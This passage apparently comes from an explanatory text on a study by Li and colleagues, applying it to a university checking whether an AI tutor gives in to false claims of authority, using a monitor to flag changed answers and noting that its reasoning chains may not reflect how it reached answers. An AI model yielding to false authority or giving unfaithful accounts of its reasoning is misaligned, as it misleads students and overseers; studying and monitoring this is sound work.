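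Li and colleagues apply their standard to a university that wants to check whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. Based on their second study, the university could use the monitor to flag changed answers in similar cases. It could only provisionally treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning, until someone tests this by editing or cutting the chains. It should not show students the chain as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.
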